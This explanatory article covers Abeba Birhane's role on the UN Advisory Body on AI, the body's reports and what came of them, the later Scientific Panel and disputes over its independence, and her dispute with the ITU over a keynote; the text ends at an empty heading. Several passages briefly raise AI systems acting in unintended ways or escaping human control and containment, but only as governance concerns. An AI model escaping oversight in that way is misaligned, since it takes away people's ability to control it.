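# Abeba Birhane and the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI

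## What was the UN advisory body, and what was Birhane's part in it?

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (AI) was a temporary group of experts that UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened on 26 October 2023 to study how countries could govern AI together. During its twelve-month term, it published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report on 19 September 2024, both titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. One member was Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist in Dublin who audits AI systems. She methodically examines the systems and their training data for errors and harms, independently of their makers. Birhane also criticizes technology companies' influence over AI policy, and she served on the Advisory Body with executives of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

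### Origins and mandate

The plan for such a group dates from 2020. Guterres had set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in 2018, which reported in 2019, and on 11 June 2020 he responded with the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2020). The *Roadmap* described three shortcomings on AI. Developing countries were largely absent from the prominent international forums. More than 160 sets of ethical principles for AI existed, with no common platform to connect them. Public authorities needed more expertise to oversee AI and to apply it to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals, such as ending hunger and reducing inequality, that UN member states set themselves for 2030. Guterres said he intended to establish an advisory body to guide him and the international community on these matters.

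Under the 2020 plan, this body was to consist of member states, UN entities, interested companies, universities and civil society groups. Three years later, Guterres instead convened individuals who each served in a personal capacity, so no member could commit a government or a company to anything.

The Advisory Body's role was only to "undertake analysis and advance recommendations" on international governance, under the terms of reference annexed to its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024). It could not make rules, inspect a company or instruct a UN agency. Its reports went to the Secretary-General and the member states, who were free to ignore them. It also had to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives" in AI governance, a phrase that puts companies' claims beside those of governments without defining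 either. The most ambitious part of the mandate allowed the second report to include detailed recommendations on the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency for AI, but the members did not propose one.

Donors paid for the Advisory Body's work, outside the UN's regular budget. It was supported by a small secretariat in the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, Amandeep Singh Gill. Gill had been executive director of the earlier panel on digital cooperation and also sat on the Advisory Body.

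At the launch, Guterres promised that the group would work independently (*Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*). He wanted preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on international governance, on a shared understanding of the risks, and on ways to use AI to speed up the SDGs. He said that progress towards the goals was "in deep trouble" and that AI could help to turn that around. The advice was to feed into negotiations over the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that governments hoped to adopt at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024.

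### The members

The UN issued a public call for nominations in August 2023. Anyone could be nominated, or nominate themselves, until the end of that month, according to the text circulated by eTrade for all as *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Guterres chose the members from these nominees and those that member states put forward. The UN received more than 2,000 nominations, and the final body had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

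Announcements from October 2023 give other totals. The Mozilla Foundation (2023) gave 32 when it announced Birhane's appointment, probably taking the figure from the UN's initial plan for "up to 32 experts" (United Nations, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*). Trinity College Dublin and the United Nations University (2023) both gave 38, which matches the terms of reference. These provide for 38 members plus a "member Secretary", evidently Gill.

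The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's Secretary of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists a post and a country for almost every member. By a rough count, 15 of the 39 members worked at universities or research institutes, and nine worked for governments, parliaments or courts. Five came from technology companies, a modest share, although one of them was a co-chair. They were Manyika, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Mira Murati of OpenAI, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models. The others included several people from foundations and non-profits, the deputy head of an Israeli health service and the founder of a political-risk consultancy.

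Fourteen members came from the UN's "Western European and Others" regional group, which includes the United States, Israel and New Zealand. Asia and the Pacific had 11, Africa six, Latin America and the Caribbean four, and Eastern Europe three. (Gill has no country on the list.) The countries listed seem to be the members' nationalities. Manyika is listed under Zimbabwe, Murati under Albania and Crampton under New Zealand, though all three worked for American companies. The three members listed under the United States were the consultant, the president of a foundation and a scholar. The members' nationalities were therefore more widely spread than their employers' countries. Birhane is listed under Ethiopia, as Senior Advisor in AI Accountability at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser.

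### Birhane before the appointment

Birhane is from Ethiopia and completed a doctorate in cognitive science at University College Dublin in 2021. In her best-known work from those years, a 2020 audit, she and the machine-learning scientist Vinay Prabhu examined large collections of labelled pictures that researchers used to train image-recognition systems, including ImageNet and 80 Million Tiny Images. They found racist and misogynistic labels, which led the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to withdraw 80 Million Tiny Images. Birhane also wrote about what she called the algorithmic colonisation of Africa. She worked with Rediet Abebe and others to study why sharing data is difficult there and who holds the power when data is shared.

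Birhane's biography in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* includes a best-paper award from the 2019 Black in AI workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, and a distinguished-paper award from the 2022 conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency. *Time* magazine put Birhane on its first list of the hundred most influential people in AI in September 2023, about seven weeks before the UN announcement.

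By then she was an adviser at Mozilla and an adjunct assistant professor in the School of Computer Science and Statistics at Trinity College Dublin. She had previously been a Senior Fellow in Trustworthy AI at Mozilla, and the Mozilla Foundation says that as an adviser she helped to inform its research and advocacy. According to a short United Nations biography, *Abeba Birhane*, she also sat on Ireland's newly formed AI Advisory Council while serving on the Advisory Body.

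### From the first meeting to the final report

The members first met online on 27 October 2023, the day after the launch, and then in person in New York on 7 and 8 December. These dates come from a draft slide deck with the same title as the reports, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity*. The interim report appeared on 21 December, less than two months after the group had formed, as the law professor David Kaye (2024) noted in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*. The interim report was about thirty pages long and covered principles and functions, leaving the choice of institutions for later.

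According to an annex to the United Nations' interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (December 2023), the members organised themselves into five working groups: opportunities and enablers, risks and challenges, interoperability, alignment with norms and values, and international institutions. Ten further themes, such as gender, equity, open source and human rights, cut across all five. Over the year the working groups held more than 40 meetings.

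The Advisory Body spent much of the first half of 2024 consulting. Its final report lists 47 engagements between January and the end of May, including briefings for member states, the World Economic Forum in Davos, and visits to China and Silicon Valley. The United Nations classed 15 of them under Europe and two under Africa. This balance is awkward for a project prompted by the absence of developing countries, although ten more engagements count as global and one of the European ones was a dialogue between the African Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The Advisory Body also held 19 "deep dives", sessions with specialists on subjects including children, agriculture, faith, the future of work, and peace and security, which had three sessions.

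In May 2024 Gill's office ran a survey on the members' behalf. It asked experts how worried they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the following 18 months, and 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned. The 348 respondents came from 68 countries, and half were nationals of the Western European and Others group. The office invited its own contacts and the members', then added people suggested by respondents or regional networks. Because this method drew on people already close to the process, the answers are weak evidence of what experts in general think.

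The members met in person twice more in these months. ITU's *UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI meeting* (2024) records that they met from 11 to 13 March in Geneva, at the headquarters of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that organises the yearly AI for Good Global Summit. The third and last meeting was in Singapore on 28 and 29 May. Artigas spoke from there by live link to an ITU event. According to the summary in ITU's *AI Governance Day*, she said the body had so far held more than 40 consultations, involving over 1,000 experts, and had reached six conclusions. These already resembled the eventual recommendations. She hoped to publish in early summer. The terms of reference allowed until 31 August, and the final report came out on 19 September, three days before the Summit of the Future opened. By then the UN put the number of people it had consulted at more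 than 2,000.

### What membership committed a member to

According to the same statement in both reports, members took part in their personal capacity, and the reports' language does not imply endorsement by their employers. The text "represents a majority consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous") with the findings and recommendations.

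Such a clause allows a Microsoft executive, a Russian academic and a digital-rights campaigner from Pakistan to put their names to one document, but readers cannot tell from it who disagreed, or about what. Birhane's name in the list of members is evidence that she broadly agreed with the final report. It does not establish that she supported any particular recommendation, and readers cannot assume that she opposed the passages that fit badly with her other published work.

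Birhane held no office that would tie her to the drafting. Besides the co-chairs, the final report lists two co-rapporteurs, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University. Manyika, Kitano, Bremmer and Omar Sultan Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, spoke for the group in public beside Guterres in Davos, at the *Secretary-General's joint press encounter with members of the UN High-level Advisory Body*. No known public record shows which working group Birhane joined, which consultations she took part in or what she thought of the drafts.

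When Trinity College Dublin announced the appointment, Birhane said that current accounts of AI nearly always overemphasise "abstract potential and future benefits" and neglect "actual concrete harms". She said they rarely mention that a handful of corporations benefit from the technology while people at the margins of society are often disproportionately harmed. She also said she was honoured to join and would do her best to keep these questions in the discussion. The university's announcement also quoted Guterres, who said AI's potential for good was "difficult even to grasp". In his speech at the launch he had also spoken of bias, surveillance and the concentration of expertise in a few companies and countries, so their views were closer than these quotations suggest. But he had convened the group partly to find ways of using AI for the SDGs, and Birhane joined it doubting the usual case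 for the benefits.

Birhane's later interviews add very little about her year on the Advisory Body. An interview with the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, published in February 2026 as *AI for Good*, mentions the body only in the biographical note. In another, recorded in 2025 for the podcast Computer Says Maybe, Birhane mentioned it to explain how she came to know people at ITU. She said they had invited her to the AI for Good summit every year for a panel or a fireside chat, but she had never felt compelled to go until they offered her a keynote on the main stage.

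## What does the final report recommend, and what came of it?

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations in September 2024. By December 2026, UN member states had carried out two of them by creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on its governance. A UN office had taken on much of the third recommendation to see progress. The other four, including a fund for countries that cannot afford the basics of AI, had made much less visible progress.

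### Gaps in AI governance

The Advisory Body found gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. To show the gap in representation, it checked which countries had joined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. These were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, ministerial statements by the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. According to the United Nations, seven countries were party to all seven and 118 were party to none. The 118 include 48 of the 54 African states and 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, but no country in the Western European and Others group.

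The seven countries are the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, no other country could have joined them all, so this half of the comparison is not very informative. The figure of 118 is more informative, although it leaves out regional agreements and the UN's own instruments, such as the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. Some of the initiatives accept new members, but the Advisory Body doubted that this would bring in enough countries quickly enough.

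Coordination was poor even inside the UN. The Advisory Body listed 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. It used the term "implementation gap" to mean that governments and companies rarely have to account for their promises, and that many countries lack the means to use AI. None of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country. The UN calls this only a proxy, since most such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs.

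The executive summary includes the sentence "The concentration of decision-making in the AI technology sector cannot be justified." The main text omits that sentence but repeats most of the surrounding passage. Elsewhere, the main text contains a warning that a handful of private developers hold much of the wealth and decision-making power, and it raises the question of how to involve them in governance without undermining the public interest.

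### What the consultations found

Besides its meetings with governments, the Advisory Body drew on "deep dives" with more than 500 expert participants. The main text gives the number of sessions as 18, but the annex lists 19. The body also received over 250 written submissions from more than 150 organisations and 100 individuals. The most widely supported principle was that AI governance should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other international commitments. Some respondents asked for a new institution with "muscle and teeth".

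The risk survey of May 2024 also asked the experts about 14 kinds of harm. Damage to the reliability of public information worried the most people, with 78 per cent concerned or very concerned, followed by the use of AI by states in armed conflict (75 per cent), inequality arising from control over the technology (74 per cent) and malicious use by criminals or terrorists (72 per cent). Fewer than half were concerned or very concerned about AI systems acting in unintended ways. Women were more concerned than men about all 14 harms, and respondents from outside the Western group were more concerned than those within it about 12. African respondents had the highest average overall concern. People who said they had expertise in training or developing AI were only slightly less worried than the rest. These differences are suggestive at best because of how the organisers recruited the sample.

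In August 2024, 121 people responded to a second, smaller survey on AI's benefits. They rated AI's contribution to most of the SDGs on a scale from 1 (no positive impact) to 5 (transformative positive impact). For richer countries, the average was 2.67 for health and 1.43 for reducing inequality. For poorer countries, which were rated only by respondents who knew the context, the averages were 2.15 and 1.37. These low scores don't account for any harm, because the survey covered only positive effects.

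### The seven recommendations

The interim report proposed seven functions for international governance, ranging from "soft" tasks such as scanning for new developments to "hard" ones such as enforcing binding rules. The final report's recommendations are near the soft end of that range.

The first recommendation was an independent scientific panel of 30 to 50 experts, who would serve unpaid and in a personal capacity. They would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests on uses of AI for the SDGs, and extra reports when new dangers appeared. One model for the panel was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

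The second recommendation was a policy dialogue, open to all member states and held twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. Governments would compare their approaches, discuss the panel's findings and voluntarily report serious AI incidents. Part of each session would be for outsiders, "in particular, technology companies and civil society representatives". The United Nations also names existing events where such groups could take part in AI policy, including the ITU's AI for Good meeting, the Internet Governance Forum and UNESCO's forum on AI ethics.

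The third proposal, an AI standards exchange, would also include technology companies, along with standards organisations, civil society and members of the scientific panel. The bodies that write technical standards do not agree on what words such as "fairness" and "transparency" mean. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate their quality and identify where new ones were needed.

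Three recommendations concern how AI's benefits are distributed. A capacity development network would link training centres and give researchers, officials and social entrepreneurs access to expertise, data and computing power. A global fund would help pay for these things in countries that could not otherwise obtain them. The Advisory Body estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind from companies. A global data framework would set common principles for the data used to train AI. It would include template contracts and data trusts, in which trustees control access to data on behalf of the people it comes from.

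The Advisory Body did not claim that such measures would be enough for development. It wrote that AI is "no panacea" and is only one part of a broader set of solutions. Its list of risks includes both too little use of AI and "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can solve most social problems.

The seventh recommendation was to create a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General. The office would support the other six recommendations and advise him on AI.

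### Why there was no new agency

The Advisory Body concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an international agency with monitoring, verification and enforcement powers, and that member states had little desire for an expensive new organisation. People who gave feedback on the interim report also pointed out that states would first have to agree on treaty obligations for such an agency to enforce.

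The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power in exchange for checks that they are not building weapons. The Advisory Body thought this comparison was limited. Nuclear programmes depend on particular materials, which states largely control, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide. Neither is likely to be true of weapons that use AI.

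The report did set out possible reasons why states might reconsider, namely the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence". The United Nations acknowledges that if states wait for a threat to emerge, they may respond too late. Its answer was continued scientific assessment and dialogue, with governments still deciding whether to go further.

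### Criticism of the two reports

Some criticisms of the interim report influenced the final one, or at least anticipated its changes. Kaye had asked why making countries' rules compatible would remedy concentrated power, and why the Advisory Body ignored competition law. He also found the omission of the UN's human rights office glaring. The final report gives that office a role and cites the UN's principles on business and human rights. It leaves competition policy to national and regional authorities, and still treats compatible rules as a goal.

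Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School in Berlin, objected to how the interim report described AI. In *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, she argued that AI is a collection of software techniques and services, so it makes little sense to ask what "AI" will do, and that responsibility belongs to the people who develop, sell and use particular products. She thought that presenting AI as unknowable helped those who did not want regulation, and that too much of the text served "the interests of big tech and surveillance". She also complained that the report neglected UNESCO's recommendation.

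The final report calls AI a "suite of technologies" and repeatedly refers to UNESCO's work, but it also states that no one understands AI's inner workings well enough to control its outputs fully. That claim is compatible with Bryson's main point, since a company can be responsible for a product it does not fully understand. The Advisory Body said the same when it complained that decision makers were not held accountable for such systems.

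A week after the final report appeared, Scott Timcke of the African think tank Research ICT Africa argued that it avoided the material basis of AI. In *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's “Governing AI for Humanity”*, Timcke (2024) said that shared commitments are unlikely to settle where data centres are, which laws govern them and who controls them. He called the decision to set weapons aside a significant error. He also thought that the report gave concentrated power less prominence than the first draft had, and that redistribution remained a distant prospect.

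The Advisory Body can partly answer Timcke's criticism about weapons. In a separate box in the final report, it urges states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 and says that machines should not make decisions to kill. Yet none of the seven recommendations deals with weapons, and the AI office was to focus on civilian uses. Timcke's criticism about redistribution is stronger. Even the upper estimate for the fund was less than 1 per cent of private investment in AI in 2023, and contributions would be voluntary. The Advisory Body proposed to reduce the concentration of power by widening access to data and computing, but it proposed few direct limits on the companies that control them.

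Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that had supported the members' work, was disappointed for a different reason. In the interim report, the advisory body had promised to decide which functions the world needed before deciding which institutions should perform them. According to Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), the final report instead filled gaps in existing arrangements and gave less weight to aligning countries' rules with human rights. The organisation also feared that outside groups would find it harder to influence a central office in New York than the UN's scattered forums.

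The members had anticipated part of this complaint. They wrote that human rights applied to every recommendation and that they had considered what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. The second point explains their modest proposals, but it does not show that the new institutions would change anyone's behaviour.

### The Scientific Panel

Within days of the final report, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, which took up the report's first two recommendations. As Global Partners Digital explained, the Compact left the details to further negotiation in the General Assembly. In August 2025 the Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

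Guterres proposed 40 experts on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly appointed them for three years from 12 February, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. He called the decision a "foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI" (Euronews, 2026). The Advisory Body had suggested the same size and term. Birhane does not appear to be a member. IISD's account does not mention her, and the list has one place for Ethiopia and none for Ireland, where she works.

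The Scientific Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It covered seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. It described a dilemma for governments, which may find it is too late to act by the time evidence of a harm is clear. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, by Xinhua (2026), quotes both co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa said the forces driving AI were "not the forces that will deliver its benefits". According to *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern*, by The Next Web (2026), the report also found that two countries held roughly 90 per cent of the computing power behind the leading AI systems.

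Bengio's warning is similar to the Advisory Body's first trigger for considering an agency. It also shows a change in emphasis since 2024, when the experts placed unintended actions by AI systems near the bottom of their concerns.

Some critics thought the Scientific Panel had adopted the industry's way of describing its products. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objected to the Panel's definition of AI as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Under the OECD's 2019 definition, humans set a system's objectives, but the Panel's definition mentions neither humans nor objectives. Bryson had made much the same complaint about the interim report two years earlier. Salvaggio acknowledged that one passage attributes harm to design and deployment decisions, but he thought the rest of the Panel's report undermined it.

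### The dispute over independence

Governments argued about the Scientific Panel's independence before it existed. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, described the talks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative link to the experts and more say in nominating them. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides broadly agreed on keeping large technology companies at a distance, yet four of the panel's 40 members work primarily for such companies in the United States. The founding resolution did not settle how the panel would make its rules of procedure.

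In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) noted that the report named its funders but gave no amounts or conditions, and that it contained no declarations of members' interests. The funders were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from the technology sector. All except Spain had also supported the Advisory Body. Virginia Dignum had been a member of that body and so had helped to recommend the panel she was now criticising.

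Tucker and colleagues said they had found no evidence of capture. They wanted published declarations of interest, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and a clearer account of how the experts chose their priorities. They also objected to the statement that no member endorses every point, because it hides what the members disagree about. The Advisory Body's reports carried a very similar statement.

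In September the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Scientific Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. A tie to a company's funder is weaker than a tie to the company, and it does not show that anyone altered a finding. But such ties strengthen the case for the disclosures that Tucker and colleagues requested in July.

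### The Dialogue and the other recommendations

The Global Dialogue held its first substantive session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the same week as the ITU's AI for Good summit. The next is due in New York in 2027, so the meetings are less frequent than the Advisory Body wanted. The UN says the Dialogue is not a regulatory or enforcement body, which is consistent with the Advisory Body's recommendation.

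The global fund was still a proposal in July 2026. The Scientific Panel supported it in its preliminary report, but Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* criticised the fund as a way to respond to concentrated power. The article pointed out that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models.

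The clearest product of the capacity-building work so far is a brief that the Scientific Panel issued in November 2026. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that countries need not develop the most advanced models to benefit from AI, and that specialised applications in health and agriculture already had documented benefits. It also found that AI performs substantially worse in many underrepresented languages. Such advice could help countries plan, but the proposed network was also supposed to provide trainers, data and computing power.

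The AI office exists in a broader form as the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which grew out of the technology envoy's office and handles AI along with other digital matters. In September 2026 its website, as seen on the page for *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, listed the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and an "AI Governance for Humanity Lab" under AI governance. It did not list the fund, the capacity network, the standards exchange or the data framework. This does not prove that work on them had stopped, since other agencies could be responsible, and the ITU already works on technical standards.

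The office's role is contentious. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments had not wanted the office to run the Scientific Panel's secretariat and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. A month later, Tucker and colleagues reported that the secretariat was in the office anyway and asked for a firewall between the office's policy work and the experts' science. Any change may have to wait for a new Secretary-General. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) observed in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that Guterres is stepping down after a decade, while the institutions he promoted are still taking shape.

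## What does Birhane say about companies' influence on AI rules?

Birhane objects mainly to technology companies helping to write the rules for products they sell. Within weeks of joining the Advisory Body, she told the Irish technology site Silicon Republic that Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta were involved in both the EU's AI Act and the British government's AI summit of November 2023. She called this a conflict of interest and compared it to "handing over cancer research to tobacco companies", since such firms have an interest in hiding the problems.

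The published interview contains nothing about the Microsoft and OpenAI executives on the Advisory Body, so it is unclear whether she thought the objection applied to the group she had just joined.

The argument holds even if no one acts in bad faith. A company that sells AI gains when people adopt it and loses when a rule delays a product or makes the company pay for harm. It usually knows more than outsiders about the product's faults. If it helps draft the rule, it has a reason and an opportunity to play down those faults.

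The tobacco comparison is imperfect. Cancer researchers try to establish facts, and a company that distorts their work makes their findings unreliable. Lawmakers, however, openly weigh competing interests and expect companies to argue for their own. Birhane's objection is strongest where officials also depend on the companies for facts.

### Evidence from research papers

Birhane's own evidence concerns research, not lawmaking. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied the 100 most cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 editions of two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and annotated more than 3,500 sentences by hand. They recorded every "value", meaning a property presented as desirable in research, such as accuracy or novelty.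 They began with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, added other values as they read, and ended with 59. They also graded whether each paper connected its project to a social need and whether it discussed possible harm.

Ninety-six per cent of the papers valued performance. Sixty-eight per cent mentioned no social need, and 4 per cent made a rigorous case that the work would meet one. Ninety-eight per cent did not mention possible harm, and none mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Many papers praised efficiency, but only 15 per cent of those valued methods that need few resources. More often, an efficient method let researchers build something larger with the same resources. Birhane and colleagues concluded that the field defines its values in ways that favour those who already have the most data and computing power.

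They also recorded who employed the papers' authors and who funded the work. The corporate share grew on every measure:

| Share of papers with | 2008/09 | 2018/19 |
|---|---|---|
| An author from any company | 24% | 55% |
| An author from a Big Tech company | 13% | 47% |
| An author or funding from any company | 45% | 79% |
| An author or funding from Big Tech | 21% | 66% |

The web page *Corporate Affiliations and Funding of Machine Learning Papers* (2021) gives a steeper rise in Big Tech's presence, from 11 to 58 per cent. These figures come from the first version of the study, which Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) posted a year before publication, and the revised figures in the published version replace them.

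The counts of authors and funders are more reliable than the percentages for values, which depend on judgement. For 40 per cent of the papers, a second researcher repeated the annotation. The two researchers agreed 87 per cent of the time on the values in a sentence, but their agreement on the values in each paper scored only 0.45 on a scale that corrects for chance, which Birhane and colleagues call moderate. Agreement was higher on social needs (0.60) and possible harms (0.79). The sample ends before NeurIPS began to require statements on broader impacts, so later papers may mention harm more often.

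The study does not show why companies became so prominent. Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, whose automated count it cites, found that by 2019 about a third of all papers at the two conferences had a corporate author. Corporate authors were therefore more common on the most cited papers than on papers in general. Companies may have steered the field towards their own interests, or they may have hired strong researchers and given them more computing power, or both.

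*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites earlier research which found that 59 per cent of papers on AI's ethical and social implications in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech. These ties leave officials with fewer experts to choose from when they want advice from people with no stake in the industry, though they do not prove that companies influenced the papers' conclusions.

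### Warnings of human extinction

In May 2023, prominent AI researchers signed a statement from the research group Center for AI Safety. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some critics of the industry think such warnings help AI companies, but Birhane does not appear to have published an argument about whom they help.

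Her closest statement is in her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), where she wrote that researchers had promised human-like machines since the 1950s and had always been wrong. One of her examples is Herbert Simon's 1960 claim that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. She added that "super-intelligence" and similar ideas seem to be for techno-optimists "what doomsday is for religious cults". She was criticizing enthusiasts, but the same doubt would apply to people who fear superintelligence. Her argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because AI systems can now do a great deal that they couldn't do then.

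Others have made the argument about companies' interests. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch also compares the AI industry to the tobacco industry, in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. Cigarette companies responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research, and AlgorithmWatch thinks AI executives have a different strategy, which is to talk about existential risk. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie warned in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema, that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice-president at Google, so not everyone in the industry promotes the fear of extinction.

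People who take the risk seriously can point out that many of the warnings criticize the companies. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that his post had more than 100 million views and that more senior people had said much the same since 2023. A company may still benefit from being known for building something extremely powerful, but it gains little when a former employee publicly calls it reckless.

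They also argue that concern about extinction need not reduce concern about present harms, and that the probability of the danger matters more than who benefits from discussing it. The second point seems right, because a company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it but doesn't determine whether it is true. People who fear extinction also have at least as much reason as Birhane to object when companies write their own rules.

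### The keynote in Geneva

Birhane's most public dispute over corporate influence was about the keynote the ITU invited her to give at its 2025 AI for Good Global Summit. The ITU announced her as a speaker alongside the head of Salesforce, Amazon's chief technology officer and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal.

In the blog post *AI for Good [Appearance?]* (2025), Birhane writes that she submitted an abstract more than a month before the summit and her slides a week before. Her talk was to argue that AI often worsens the problems it is supposed to solve. On the morning of 8 July, about two hours before she was due to speak, the organisers told her they had flagged the talk. She could either change the keynote to an informal conversation without slides or remove the material they objected to.

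She gave Computer Says Maybe a slightly different account of the timing, putting the notice at two and a half hours. She also said that three men in black suits, including the ITU's deputy secretary, sat with her and went through the slides one by one. In *AI for good, with caveats*, an interview with Goudarzi (2025) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, she said she had received an email early that morning asking her to come and rehearse. She arrived just after eight o'clock, and the organisers praised her work at length before explaining what they wanted.

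According to the blog post, Birhane removed every mention of Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". On the podcast she said the organisers had asked for "war". She told Goudarzi that she had also removed a slide connecting Meta with obtaining data through illegal torrenting, a way of downloading and sharing files.

Birhane refused to drop a slide headed "No AI for War Crimes", which carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. In Goudarzi's interview, she said the organisers had told her to remove the image or add hundreds of other logos, so that it would not incriminate those five companies. According to the blog post, they then said she had to withdraw, but reversed the decision about ten minutes later. She thought they had changed their minds because another speaker had suggested she talk to *The New York Times*.

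Birhane gave the talk with the slide included. Her slides, *AI for Social Good* (2025), still referred to companies that "enable war crimes" and contained most of her criticism of AI. On the podcast, she said that the organisers had warned her not to say the forbidden words on stage, that some people walked out and that the audience applauded loudly at the end. The official video lacks the first five or six minutes, and she says nobody explained why. Later that year, she gave the uncut talk at the Mozilla Festival.

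In a brief public response, the ITU told Coda Story that all speakers were "welcome to share their personal viewpoints about the role of technology in society". Coda Story noted that the ITU did not deny demanding cuts. At the same summit, its secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, spoke of needing "all voices at the table, not just the loudest", as quoted in GZERO Media's *AI for Good depends on global cooperation, says ITU's Doreen Bogdan-Martin*. The ITU did give a well-known critic its main stage, and she criticised the companies there. But its statement does not explain the changes Birhane describes and is hard to reconcile with them. Birhane told Coda Story that nobody from the ITU had contacted her afterwards or apologised.

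Most of the details come from Birhane alone, but she has published both versions of the slides, and her three accounts agree on the main events. The slides and accounts do not establish the organisers' motives. Birhane concluded that the ITU was protecting business, and the demands about the logos and Meta fit that explanation. The ban on naming Israel or Gaza could equally reflect a UN agency's caution about accusing a member state.

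Birhane also told Goudarzi that public records showed the companies supplying cloud services and other technology that powered war. The podcast mentions Google's and Microsoft's contracts with Israel. Microsoft said in May 2025 that its reviews had found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza, and Google has said that its contract with the Israeli government is not directed at military work involving weapons or intelligence. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after press reports about the surveillance of Palestinians.

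Before one of the summits, a group of AI scholars and human rights advocates made a broader demand in the open letter *No AI for Atrocity Crimes; No Safe Space for Complicit Tech Companies*. They urged the UN to stop lending legitimacy to an industry they accused of enabling grave violations of international law.

### Who spoke on the main stage

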